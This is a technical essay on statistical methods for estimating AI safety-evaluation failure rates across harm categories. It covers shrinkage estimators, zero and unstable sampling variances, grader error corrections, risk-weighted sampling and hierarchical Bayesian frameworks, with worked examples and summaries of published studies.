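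Testing whether A = 0 is more useful with many categories, but the test may then reject because of only a few of them. *Small Area Estimation With Uncertain Random Effects* (2015) points out that rejection is usually due to a few areas far from their regression predictions. It proposes a mixture model in which areas that the covariates explain well deviate little or not at all from their predictions, and the others deviate randomly. This would suit an evaluation in which the AI fails at nearly the same rate in most harm categories and much more often in a few, since those few would no longer determine the value of A used for every category. But the model also has to estimate what share of categories are exceptions, and eight categories provide very little information about that.

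## Rare failures and unreliable sampling variances

So far, the eight hypothetical categories have all had the same sampling variance, 3.84 squared percentage points, because the calculations used the pooled failure rate of 4%. An evaluator could instead calculate each category's variance from its own measured rate. When failures are rare, the estimate of A can be zero under one method and positive under the other. Using each category's own rate also gives a sampling variance of zero to any category with no measured failures.

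### A category with no failures

If no response in a category fails, the measured rate p is zero, and so is the estimated sampling variance p(1 − p)/n. As long as A is positive, the shrinkage factor V_i/(V_i + A) is also zero, so the model's estimate of the failure rate is exactly 0%, whatever the rates in the other categories. All three terms of the mean squared error contain V_i, so the estimated error is zero too.

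A zero estimate of A gives a category's own result no weight, whereas a zero sampling variance gives it full weight. If both are zero, the shrinkage factor is 0/0 and the category's estimate is undefined.

Suppose the category with one failure in 100 prompts had none, and the other seven kept their results. With sampling variances based on the pooled rate, the estimate of A would be 0.97 and the estimated failure rate for that category would be 3.1%. With a variance based on the category's own rate, the estimated failure rate would be 0%, with no margin of error.

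Finding no failures in a small sample is weak evidence that the true failure rate is near zero. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the true rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of containing no failures. For n independent prompts, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Prompts, none failing | Exact 95% upper limit | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
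| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

These limits are one-sided. The upper ends of the two-sided exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval are 16.8%, 3.6% and 0.4%. If eight categories all had a true failure rate of 1%, an evaluation with 100 prompts in each would have a 97% chance of including at least one category with no failures.

### Low counts look precise

Small nonzero counts can also make sampling variances unreliable. Liu, Lahiri and Kalton point out that when a true proportion is very small, the sampling variance depends heavily on its exact value, which the analyst is trying to estimate. In the example, one failure in 100 gives a variance of 0.99 and six failures give 5.64. The model would treat the first category as measured almost six times as precisely as the second, although both had 100 prompts.

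These variances also distort the general mean, because the model gives more weight to categories that seem precise. If A is zero, each category's weight is nearly proportional to 1 divided by its measured rate. The weighted mean is then close to the harmonic mean of the measured rates, which is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the rates are equal. For the eight categories, it is 2.9% instead of 4.0%. Adding more categories would not remove this bias.

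The estimate of A also changes. A common moment method, developed by DerSimonian and Laird for combining medical trials, compares Σ r_i²/V_i with m − 1, its expected value if A is zero. With the pooled variance, the sum is 6.77 and the estimate is zero, as before. With each category's own variance, the sum is 9.8 and the estimate is 1.2. With those variances, Fay and Herriot's method gives 0.9 and REML gives 1.5. Prasad and Rao's method still gives zero because it doesn't weight the squared residuals by precision.

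With A = 1.2, the weighted mean is 3.3%. Shrinkage moves the category with one failure to 2.0% and the three categories with six failures each to 3.7%, so even the worst categories get a rate below the overall failure rate of 4%. The eight reported rates average 3.3%, which would mean 26 failures in 800 prompts, but there were 32.

Bell, in *Examining Sensitivity of Small Area Inferences to Uncertainty About Sampling Error Variances*, worked out how much a wrong V_i costs when the regression prediction and A are known. If w is the correct weight on the direct estimate and w' is the weight the analyst uses, the mean squared error rises by the fraction

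(w − w')²/(w(1 − w)).

Using half or double the true V_i raises the error by no more than about 10%. But if the true V_i is five times A and the analyst uses a quarter of it, the direct estimate gets a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.17, and the error rises by about 55%.

Underestimating a category's sampling variance distorts the reported error more than it worsens the estimate. Suppose A is 4 and a category whose correct sampling variance is 3.84 is assigned 0.99 because it had one failure. By Bell's formula, the estimate's squared error rises 34%, from 1.96 to 2.63, but the analyst would report it as 0.79.

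Bell's calculation treats errors in V_i as unrelated to errors in the measured rate. With failure counts the two are correlated, because a category that has few failures by chance also gets a small V_i. Rates that are too low by chance therefore shrink too little and rates that are too high shrink too much, which is why the average in the example is too low.

### Smoothing the variances

The simplest remedy is to use the pooled rate in p(1 − p)/n for every category. The variance then depends only on the number of prompts, so a failure count that is low by chance can't make a category's rate look precise. If the evaluator has covariates, the regression prediction for each category can replace the pooled rate.

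Using the pooled rate introduces its own, smaller error. With 100 prompts, a category with a true failure rate of 10% has a sampling variance of 9.0 squared percentage points, but the pooled rate gives it 3.84. The model will therefore shrink that category's estimate less than it would with the true variance. An evaluator looking for dangerous categories may not mind the weaker shrinkage, but the estimate's error margin will be too narrow.

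Statistical offices often use a fitted formula, called a generalised variance function, to predict the sampling variance from the sizes of the estimate and the sample. Bell reports that Gershunskaya and Lahiri compared several approaches on a US employment survey. Variances calculated separately for each group had little bias but were very unstable, while those from a model were stable but biased. Averaging the two kinds, as Fay and Herriot do with rates, gave variances with low bias and much better stability.

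Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, wanted a remedy that software could apply without an expert. They add imaginary data. If y of n responses failed, the adjusted rate is

(y + y')/(n + n'),

where y' and n' are the failures and responses in an imaginary earlier sample. The analyst then calculates the variance from the combined data with the usual formula. In household surveys, which interview people in clusters such as villages, they add one imaginary cluster with the national rate, and only where the variance formula breaks down.

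They tested this by simulating 1,000 surveys of Zambia's districts, with a national rate of 4.2%. Depending on the province, the variance formula failed in 9% to 28% of districts. Under every method, the 80% intervals covered the true rate less than 80% of the time. Coverage was best when the adjustment applied only to districts with failed variances, and worst with no adjustment. Adjusting every district did best on a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. The intervals were for the direct estimates, so the simulation didn't test whether the adjustment improves intervals for shrunken estimates.

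In their analysis of real data on underweight Zambian children, leaving out the problem areas raised the estimated national rate. Of 115 districts, three had no data and 24 had no usable variance, mostly because the survey found no cases there. The unadjusted model treated all 27 as missing and predicted their rates from the others. Combining its district estimates gave a national rate of 4.7%, compared with 4.4% from the adjusted model and 4.2% from the survey itself. An evaluation script that drops harm categories with an undefined variance would also make the AI system look worse overall, because it would drop the safest categories.

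A variance estimate of zero could also hide a bad category. In Lavushimanda district, 2 of 22 children in one cluster and 3 of 33 in the other were underweight for their height. Both rates are 9.1%, so the estimated variance was zero and the unadjusted model discarded the district's data. That model predicted a rate of 5.1% and ranked the district 35th, whereas the adjusted model predicted 7.4% and ranked it seventh.

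Adding imaginary data doesn't fully correct a variance that is too low. For a category with no failures in 100 prompts, adding 25 imaginary prompts with one failure gives a rate of 0.8% and a variance of 0.63 squared percentage points, which is still only a sixth of what the pooled rate implies. The adjustment also moves the rate toward the average before the Fay–Herriot model moves it again. Wakefield and colleagues suggest that this may smooth the estimates in advance, and they don't yet know what share of areas an analyst can reasonably adjust.

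### Transforming the rates

Another approach is to transform the rates, usually to log-odds, and apply the Fay–Herriot model on the new scale. The standard model in *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses log-odds and approximates the variance on that scale by V_i/(p(1 − p))². For independent prompts, this equals 1/(n·p(1 − p)). Both this variance and the log-odds are infinite for a category with no failures.

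Using log-odds also reverses the bias, because categories with more failures now look more precise. One failure in 100 gives a sampling variance of 1.01, while six in 100 give 0.18. The estimate of A for the eight categories is zero again, but the prediction is 4.5% instead of 4.0%.

The arcsine transformation avoids both problems by making the variance almost independent of the rate. On the scale arcsin(√p), the sampling variance is approximately 1/(4n), which depends only on the number of prompts, n. A category with no failures has a value of 0 on this scale and the same variance as any other category of its size.

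Converting the results back to ordinary rates causes a bias, which Hirose, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023) correct for proportions. Hirose, Ghosh and Oka (2025), in *Bias Corrected Variance Stabilizing Transformation for Small Area Estimation*, extend the correction to other kinds of data. The bias arises because the average of a transformed rate is not the transform of the average rate. For n independent prompts, their correction for a proportion is

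(converted rate + 1/(4n))/(1 + 1/(2n)).

Without it, the prediction for the eight categories would be 3.8%. With it, the prediction is 4.0%.

The table shows how much the treatment of the sampling variances matters. All four rows use the same 32 failures and the same moment method for A.

| Treatment of sampling variances | Estimate of A | Prediction | One failure | Six failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
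| Pooled rate | Zero | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Each category's own rate | Positive | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Log-odds, own rate | Zero | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Arcsine, with bias correction | Positive | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

The positive estimate of A in the arcsine row is not good evidence of real differences between categories. The variance 1/(4n) is a large-sample approximation, and Hirose and colleagues' theory assumes that each category has at least a moderately large sample. With 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 4%, the exact variance on the arcsine scale is about a fifth higher, and using it makes the estimate of A zero again. The transformation solves the problem of the category with no failures, but an evaluator who expects only a few failures per category should calculate the variance exactly.

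### Modelling the counts

A binomial model does not need a sampling variance as an input. If a category's true rate is theta_i, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − theta_i)^n, and other counts have similar formulas. A count of zero therefore needs no special treatment, and it makes high rates unlikely without ruling them out.

The model still needs a distribution for the true rates. A beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. It has two parameters, a and b, which act like a failures and b successes in an imaginary earlier test. After y failures in n prompts, the estimated rate is

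(a + y)/(a + b + n).

If the true rates have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 points, then a is 3.8 and b is 91.2. A category with no failures in 100 prompts gets an estimate of 1.9%, and one with six failures gets 5.0%. These nearly match the Fay–Herriot estimates with A = 4 and the pooled sampling variance, but the beta model gives better intervals. For the category with no failures, its 95% interval is about 0.5% to 4.3%, whereas the normal model's extends below zero.

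The other common choice is a normal distribution for the log-odds of the true rates. This gives a mixed logistic model, which can easily include covariates.

Neither model prevents a zero estimate of the variance between categories. With n prompts in each of m categories and no covariates, the likelihood in both models falls as that variance increases from zero if the squared deviations of the failure counts from their mean add up to no more than m·n·p(1 − p), where p is the pooled failure rate. For the eight categories, this sum is 26 and the limit is 30.7, so maximum likelihood again gives zero. In the beta model, a zero variance corresponds to an imaginary test with infinitely many prompts.

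Sen and Lahiri (2024) ran into this problem in *Estimation of finite population proportions for small areas*, when they used a mixed logistic model to estimate state results in the 2016 US presidential election. The variance estimate from the original data was positive. But in 110 of 500 data sets they simulated from the fitted model, standard software either estimated the variance as zero or failed to reach an answer. They suggest that their covariates may have explained so much that little variance remained.

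Their solution, an adjusted likelihood like Li and Lahiri's for the normal model, gives a positive estimate of the between-category variance A provided that at least one category has both failures and successes. Bayesian averaging over A also works with binomial models.

| Remedy | Works for a category with no failures | Can still estimate A as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Variances from a pooled or predicted rate | Yes | Yes |
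| Imaginary data | Yes, but the variance may stay too low | Yes |
| Log-odds of the measured rates | No | Yes |
| Arcsine | Yes | Yes |
| Binomial model, maximum likelihood | Yes | Yes |
| Binomial model, adjusted likelihood | Yes | No |
| Binomial model, averaging over A | Yes | No |

Liu and colleagues used a beta distribution for the measured rates rather than the true rates, and their computation failed whenever a measured proportion was exactly zero. They drew repeated samples from a real population of US births to compare this model with three others, including one that calculates the sampling variance from the unknown true rate. The Fay–Herriot intervals were too wide. The beta model had the least bias in small samples and came closest to the intended coverage, but they could not recommend any of the four. Adding covariates, changing the prior on A and enlarging the smallest samples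 did not bring coverage close to 95%.

A binomial model can also give poor intervals if its prior for the true rates is centred far from them. Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, tested a model whose prior was centred on a rate of 50%. Its 95% intervals reached their intended coverage only for true rates between roughly 24% and 75%. Such a default prior is unsuitable for an evaluator who expects failure rates near 4%.

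Even with a better prior, Bayesian intervals have the right coverage only on average over categories, and they miss too often for a category whose true rate is far from its prediction. Lei and Si construct intervals that aim for 95% coverage in each category separately. They use the other categories' data only to decide how to divide the 5% chance of a miss between the two ends of the interval. In their simulations, coverage improved and the intervals became wider.

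### Repeated runs and related prompts

Binomial models and the formula p(1 − p)/n both assume that the responses are independent. If an evaluator runs each of n prompts k times, the variance of the failure rate is

p(1 − p)/(nk) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. With 10 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times what the simple formula gives.

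Ignoring the correlation makes the estimate of A too large, because it then includes extra noise as well as real differences between categories. Suppose each of the eight categories had 10 prompts with 10 runs each, a correlation of 0.5 and a true failure rate of 4%. The correct sampling variance would be 21, but ignoring the correlation would give 3.84. An evaluator who used 3.84 would estimate A as about 17 on average, even though the true rates were equal.

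The evaluator can avoid this by averaging the results for each prompt and measuring how much those averages vary, but this doesn't work if there are no failures. If a model had passed all 610 runs in Anthropic's malicious coding test, the exact upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.5% if the runs were independent and 4.8% if each of the 61 prompts always gave the same result. The evaluator could not tell from the data which is closer to the truth, and would have to take the correlation between runs of the same prompt from other categories or earlier models.

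Different prompts can be related too. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2026) measured how similar in meaning the prompts are in a range of AI benchmarks, and found groups of similar prompts in every one. In four tests of resistance to attacks, treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The sampling variances in such a test could be too low by a similar factor.

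Their own model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, and it weights every group equally. This changes the estimate as well as its margin of error. One language model's average success rate on one test fell from 31% to 26%, because large groups of near-duplicates no longer dominated the average. But their model estimates the average over only the groups in the benchmark, so its intervals leave out the error from sampling those groups rather than others. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new kinds of prompt therefore can't get sampling variances from these intervals.

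### Mistakes by the grader

The person or program that grades the responses also makes mistakes. Suppose the grader catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable responses. If the true failure rate is theta, the measured rate will on average be

r·theta + f·(1 − theta).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula at the image-sharing company Pinterest, where a language model labels content. When violations are rare, wrongly flagged items matter much more than missed ones. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the content it flags doesn't break the rule.

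At a failure rate of 4%, a grader with r = 90% and f = 1% would give a measured rate of 4.6%. For a category with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be 1.9%, nearly double. Solving the formula for theta gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

theta = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

The correction divides the sampling variance by (r − f)², which increases it, and gives a negative rate for any category whose measured rate is below f. The evaluator also has to estimate f. If human reviewers check 200 acceptable responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged two, the estimate of f is 1% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. This error moves the corrected rates of all categories in the same direction, so shrinkage can't reduce it.

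A grader that makes more mistakes in some categories than in others also creates false differences. Suppose all eight categories have a true rate of 4% and the grader catches every failure, but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses in four of the categories and none in the others. The measured rates would average 5.9% in the first four and 4.0% in the rest, which adds about 1 to the estimate of A. More prompts would reduce the sampling variances but not these false differences, so the model would shrink them less. The evaluator therefore needs human checks in each category.

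Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They draw the items for human review from the same weighted sample as the main measurement, because a more convenient set could contain easier cases and lead them to underestimate the mistakes.

### Sampling where failures are likely

The remedies so far adjust the analysis of a sample with few failures. An evaluator can also collect a sample with more failures. Pinterest samples each item with probability proportional to its views times a risk score from another model. It then weights each label in inverse proportion to the item's selection probability, which removes the bias from favoring risky items. Every item has some chance of selection, and Pinterest never uses the risk score as a label.

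In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone with the same number of labels. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.5%, it raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate, the intervals became up to 63% wider but the estimates stayed unbiased.

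An AI evaluator could get risk scores from a classifier or from earlier models' failures. Suppose a harm category has a large pool of candidate prompts, and a classifier flags 10% of them. The AI system fails on 30% of the flagged prompts and 1.1% of the others, or 4% overall. A random sample of 100 prompts would produce four failures on average, while a sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged prompts would produce about 16.

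The evaluator calculates the category's rate by giving the flagged group's failure rate a weight of 0.1 and the other group's a weight of 0.9. The sampling variance falls from 3.84 to 2.2, the same as with 175 random prompts. With eight such categories and A = 4, the chance of estimating A as zero falls from 16% to about 7%.

Precision increases less than the number of failures does because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged prompts. A failure among them adds 1.8 points to the category's rate, compared with 0.2 points for a failure among the flagged prompts. There is also a 57% chance that none of the 50 unflagged prompts fail. The usual formula would then give that group a variance of zero, and the evaluator would report a rate of about 3% with a standard error of only 0.65 points. The unflagged group therefore needs a variance based on a pooled or predicted rate,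 just as a whole category with no failures does.

Sampling risky items even more heavily eventually makes the estimate worse, because the few low-risk items selected have very large weights. In the Pinterest simulation, squaring the risk scores narrowed the interval by a further 15%, but raising them to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. Dobi and colleagues recommend the mildest weighting that still finds enough violations.

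## Tests of shrinkage on AI benchmark results

The gains calculated for the eight hypothetical categories assume that the Fay–Herriot model is correct. Researchers can check for such gains on real data by treating a system's accuracy on the whole of a large benchmark as the truth, drawing a small sample from the benchmark, and seeing which estimate comes closest. Fogliato and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind on language models in 2024.

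### A test on twelve benchmarks

They used four small open models: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-3 Mini and OpenLLaMA 3B. These are far behind current systems, so their accuracy is now only of historical interest. The comparison between estimators remains more useful, because it depends mainly on how large the real differences are relative to the sampling noise.

The main test covered twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each category paired one model with one topic, which gave 40 to more than 200 categories per benchmark. Four benchmarks had no ready-made topics, so Fogliato and colleagues grouped their questions by similar wording. They drew 1,000 samples from each benchmark, usually in proportion to the size of each topic, with about ten questions from the smallest topics.

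Fogliato and colleagues use Fay and Herriot's weights but replace the linear regression with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Such a flexible model can fit the noise in the measured rates as well as the real differences, which would make the residuals and the estimate of A too small. They guard against this with cross-fitting. They split the categories into two halves, fit the trees on one half, predict the rates in the other, and estimate A from the errors of those predictions. Then they swap the halves.

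On average, the combined estimates had a mean squared error about 30% below that of the direct estimates and 20% below that of the regression alone. The regression was usually more accurate than the direct estimates in categories with 15 questions or fewer, and often less accurate in larger ones. The combined estimates stayed close to whichever was better. Analysing each model separately made the combined estimates only slightly less accurate, so most of the gain didn't depend on comparing several models.

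In another experiment, every category had the same number of questions. The table shows the median error across benchmarks as a share of the direct estimate's error. The last column shows the share that ideal weights would give if the regression's errors were independent of the sampling errors. That share is r/(1 + r), where r is the regression's relative error.

| Questions per category | Regression alone | Combined estimate | Combined, ideal weights |
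|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The actual reductions in error, 14% to 19%, are only about a third of the ideal ones. Cross-fitting probably explains part of the shortfall, because the regression inside the combined estimate is fitted to only half of the categories. The regression in the second column was fitted to all of them, including the one it was predicting, so its errors were not independent of the sampling errors. An evaluator should expect a smaller gain on real data than the formulas predict.

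The combined estimate was also less accurate than the direct one in a test on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, where the models had to write an answer that exactly matched the reference. The mean squared error was 0.0010 for the direct estimates, 0.0016 for the combined ones and 0.0195 for the regression, which correspond to typical errors of about 3, 4 and 14 percentage points. With a regression that poor, A should have been large enough to give the direct estimates about 95% of the weight, and the combined error should have been slightly below 0.0010. One possible reason it was higher is that a single value of A did not suit all the tasks.

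Shrinkage did better on two other tests with written answers. It reduced the direct estimate's error by 55% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and by 21% on TriviaQA, a quiz. The gain was largest for captions that an AI system wrote for photographs. There, the combined estimate had 80% less error than the direct estimate, and the regression had 70% less. Few photographs were sampled from each of the 40 or so groups, so the direct estimates were very noisy.

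The 95% intervals for the combined estimates were about 20% narrower on average than those for the direct estimates. But their coverage was lower, at least 90% in most cases compared with 95% for the direct intervals. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 16% narrower than a 95% one. Where coverage fell to about 90%, most of the apparent gain in precision could therefore have come from the lower coverage.

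### Cross-fitting and the zero estimate

Fogliato and colleagues estimate A as the average squared prediction error minus the average sampling variance, and replace a negative result with zero. When the estimate is zero, the interval can't be calculated because its formula divides by the estimate. The formula comes from a method designed to be robust to non-normal deviations.

With 40 or more categories and a mediocre regression, zero estimates of A should be uncommon. They would be much more common in an evaluation with eight categories. Cross-fitting would also make the results depend on how the evaluator split the categories. Suppose the first four hypothetical categories, with 1, 6, 2 and 6 failures, form one half, and the last four, with 4, 3, 6 and 4, form the other. With no covariates, the prediction for each half is the mean of the other half, 4.25% for the first and 3.75% for the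 second. Using the pooled sampling variance of 3.84, the estimate of A is 1.6 in the first half and zero in the second. The two categories with six failures in the first half then get a rate of 4.8%, while the one with six failures in the second half gets 3.75%.

Of the 35 ways to split eight categories into two halves of four, 32 give a positive estimate of A in at least one half, even though REML gives zero for the undivided data. These positive estimates are not new evidence of real differences, because the prediction errors also include the error in the other half's mean, which raises the estimate of A by about 1 on average if the true rates are equal. Cross-fitting helps little in a small evaluation without covariates, since a simple mean can't overfit the way boosted trees can.

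Fogliato and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on tables of personal data, such as criminal records and school results. On two of those eight data sets, the regression alone was more accurate than the combined estimate, though both methods still did better than direct estimation. These two data sets had fewer than ten distinct categories, which Fogliato and colleagues suggest was too few to fit the regression and estimate A well. They are also the closest in size to a typical safety evaluation. The results suggest that pooling still helps when there are few categories, but that the weights on the direct estimates and the regression can't be estimated reliably from the data.

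### Structured regression

A regression can also do the shrinking itself. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses one to estimate how well AI systems work for groups defined by several attributes at once. One example is a system that selects diabetes patients for extra care after they leave hospital. The evaluation set had 5,000 patients, but nearly half of the 32 groups by gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

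Their regression has terms for single attributes, such as age, and for every combination of them. With a separate term for each group, it could reproduce the direct estimates exactly. A penalty called the lasso discourages this. The method chooses the coefficients to minimise

Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)²/V_i + λ Σ |coefficient|,

where a larger λ means more shrinkage. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, can choose λ, so the method doesn't need an estimate of A.

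When the sampling variances are equal and each category has its own term, the lasso moves each rate toward the centre by up to a fixed number of points, rather than by a fixed fraction of the distance as the Fay–Herriot model does. If that limit is two points, the hypothetical category with one failure gets 3.0%, the one with two failures gets 4.0%, and the other six all get 4.2%. A category measured at 14% would fall only to 12%, whereas a shrinkage factor of 0.49 around a mean near 4% would take it to about 9%.

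This is useful when one category is much worse than the others. But the lasso sets small coefficients to exactly zero, so a large enough λ pools the categories completely and gives them all the same rate, as happens when A is zero. Replacing A with λ therefore doesn't remove the problem, and cross-validation has little data with only eight categories.

Herlihy and colleagues found that their method, structured regression, was considerably more accurate than direct estimation, especially for small groups, and that it could also do better than James and Stein's estimator and an empirical Bayes method. Fogliato and colleagues found their own estimator slightly more accurate than structured regression on almost all of their benchmarks. The error of structured regression averaged 68% of the direct estimate's when samples were proportional to topic size, and 73% with 20 questions in every category.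 Fogliato and colleagues advise evaluators to use whichever of the two methods is easier to implement. Evaluators whose categories combine attributes, such as harm type and language, have a good reason to choose structured regression, because the terms that remain in the model show which attributes matter.

### HiBayES and tasks that are always or never solved

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a framework for AI evaluations based on hierarchical Bayesian models, which average over possible values of the between-category variance, A. The framework pools repeated runs within tasks, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within broader domains.

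A summary of UK AISI's *HiBayES* describes three tests. The first compared one model's results on benchmarks of different sizes, and HiBayES avoided the inflated differences that ordinary t-tests can produce. The second compared two models across several subdomains. HiBayES estimated differences similar to those from t-tests, with a fuller account of the uncertainty.

The third test used GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. The AI models solved some GAIA tasks in every run and others in none, but a hierarchical model can still give such tasks finite estimates by using the results of other tasks. AISI found that a beta-binomial model fitted the GAIA results better than a binomial one. The beta-binomial model allows more variation than independent runs with a fixed success rate would produce.

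Extra variation is common in tests of agents. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that a beta-binomial model also fitted much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool use. Ignoring this variation inflates the estimate of A, as does ignoring the correlation between repeated runs.

When success rates cluster at 0% and 100%, shrinking them toward a common mean makes little sense, because a mean of 50% describes none of the tasks. The evaluator could add a covariate for difficulty, as AISI did, or pool category averages, which are less likely to be at the extremes.

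The three tests show that the method can handle awkward data, but not how much it improves accuracy, because AISI did not compare its category estimates with known true rates. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, provides some evidence on stability. As the amount of data varied, hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped AI agents changed a quarter as much as estimates from a form of resampling that also accounts for related results.

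*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the priors in HiBayES as uniform and non-informative. An evaluator who uses a uniform prior on the spread between categories should state the scale on which it is uniform, because priors uniform on A and on √A gave quite different weights for the eight hypothetical categories.

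### A range of priors instead of one

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the results for a set of priors rather than a single one and report the range, an approach called imprecise probability. Their model pools related subdomains, such as two kinds of programming task, but treats broad domains such as coding and reasoning as unrelated.

Within a domain, the true success rates follow a beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. The strength acts like a number of imaginary tasks, so a subdomain with n real tasks gives the domain mean a weight of ν/(ν + n). In terms of the between-category variance,

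A = μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1),

which means that a large ν corresponds to a small A. The prior for ν is a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, and its two parameters can each lie anywhere between 1 and 25. The prior average of ν therefore ranges from 0.04 to 25.

That range allows only weak pooling. With ν at 25, the domain mean has a weight of 20% for a subdomain with 100 tasks and about 2% for one with 1,000. In the hypothetical evaluation, the category with one failure would get a rate of 1.6% and those with six would get 5.6%, close to the measured rates. Assuming A = 4 corresponds to a ν of 95, far above this range. An evaluator who believes that harm categories are that similar would have to set a different range, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how to turn such a belief into limits for the prior.

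They compared their method with three others on simulated data from two domains, each with two subdomains of 100 to 1,000 tasks. The true overall success rate was 58.6%. When each method used the correct subdomain weights, the estimates were 57.8% from analysing the subdomains separately, 57.5% from HiBayES, and 57.4% to 58.2% from the set of priors. These differences are small compared with the 90% intervals, which were nearly six points wide.

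This comparison provides little evidence about shrinkage because it covers only the overall rate. Pooling moves subdomain rates toward each other, and those changes largely cancel in the total. Two subdomains per domain also provide almost no information about the spread between them, so the prior determines how much to pool. Some of the published results for larger samples also contain an error, since the reported medians lie below the lower end of their own 90% intervals, which is impossible.

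The tests on real models show how hard it is to decide which categories belong together. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues grouped two reading tests under the reasoning domain. GPT-4o scored 91% on one and 55% on the other, so either score would have been a poor estimate of the other.

### Pooling five laboratory tasks

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) pooled results to test whether AI helps inexperienced people carry out laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The novices used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together represent the steps of producing a virus.

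The table shows the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

| Task | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The main outcome was success on all three of the middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved it, compared with five of the 76 without, which gives a ratio of success rates of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that pooled the effect of AI across the five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The estimated ratio for the same outcome was then 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Pooling changed the estimate from a slight harm to a moderate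 benefit, although both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

For a new task of the same kind, the model predicted a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as weakly informative. With five tasks, the prior on the spread could noticeably affect the upper limit, which matters most for judging the risk.

The trial also shows how easily a zero estimate could arise in safety research. Suppose an analyst applied the Fay-Herriot method to the logarithms of the five ratios, taking standard errors from the interval widths and treating the tasks as independent. The sum Σ r_i²/V_i would be 2.9, below the 4 expected from noise alone, so the estimate of A would be zero. Every task would then get a ratio of about 1.11, with a naive interval from 0.98 to 1.27. That interval would seem to rule out a large benefit for virus production,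 even though that task's own interval extends to 3.29.

Part of the gap between 1.11 and 1.42 comes from the choice of scale. Pipetting would get nearly two thirds of the weight in the simple average because its ratio is the most precise. But about 78% of participants succeeded at it without AI, so its ratio could not have been much above 1.3 however much AI helped. Hong and colleagues modeled log-odds, which have no such ceiling.

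Their data only weakly support pooling across tasks. On a cross-validation score where higher is better, the pooled model scored −309.0 and a model with a separate effect for each task scored −310.8. Allowing for participants' skill improved the score by more than 50. The pooled estimates were similar under all the models they tried, but the estimates for individual tasks were not, so the average effect is more trustworthy than the estimate for any one task.

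### No direct test on harm rates

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shrunk failure rates across harm categories and checked the results against known rates. Llewellyn and colleagues come closest. They measured how two small language models responded to four kinds of attack, running each prompt 25 times. Their method reduced prediction error by 4% to 73% on prompts left out of the fit, but it does not pool across groups of similar prompts, so it has no between-category variance to estimate.

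Their results also show how a poorly chosen prior distorts low rates. One version of the statistical model treated every prompt separately, with a prior that made all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely. This prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each prompt's 25 runs. On a test of whether AI models would recommend software packages that don't exist, the prior raised the measured rate from 4% to 7%. Grouping the prompts brought the estimate down to 5%, because the two imaginary results were then added once per group instead of once per prompt.

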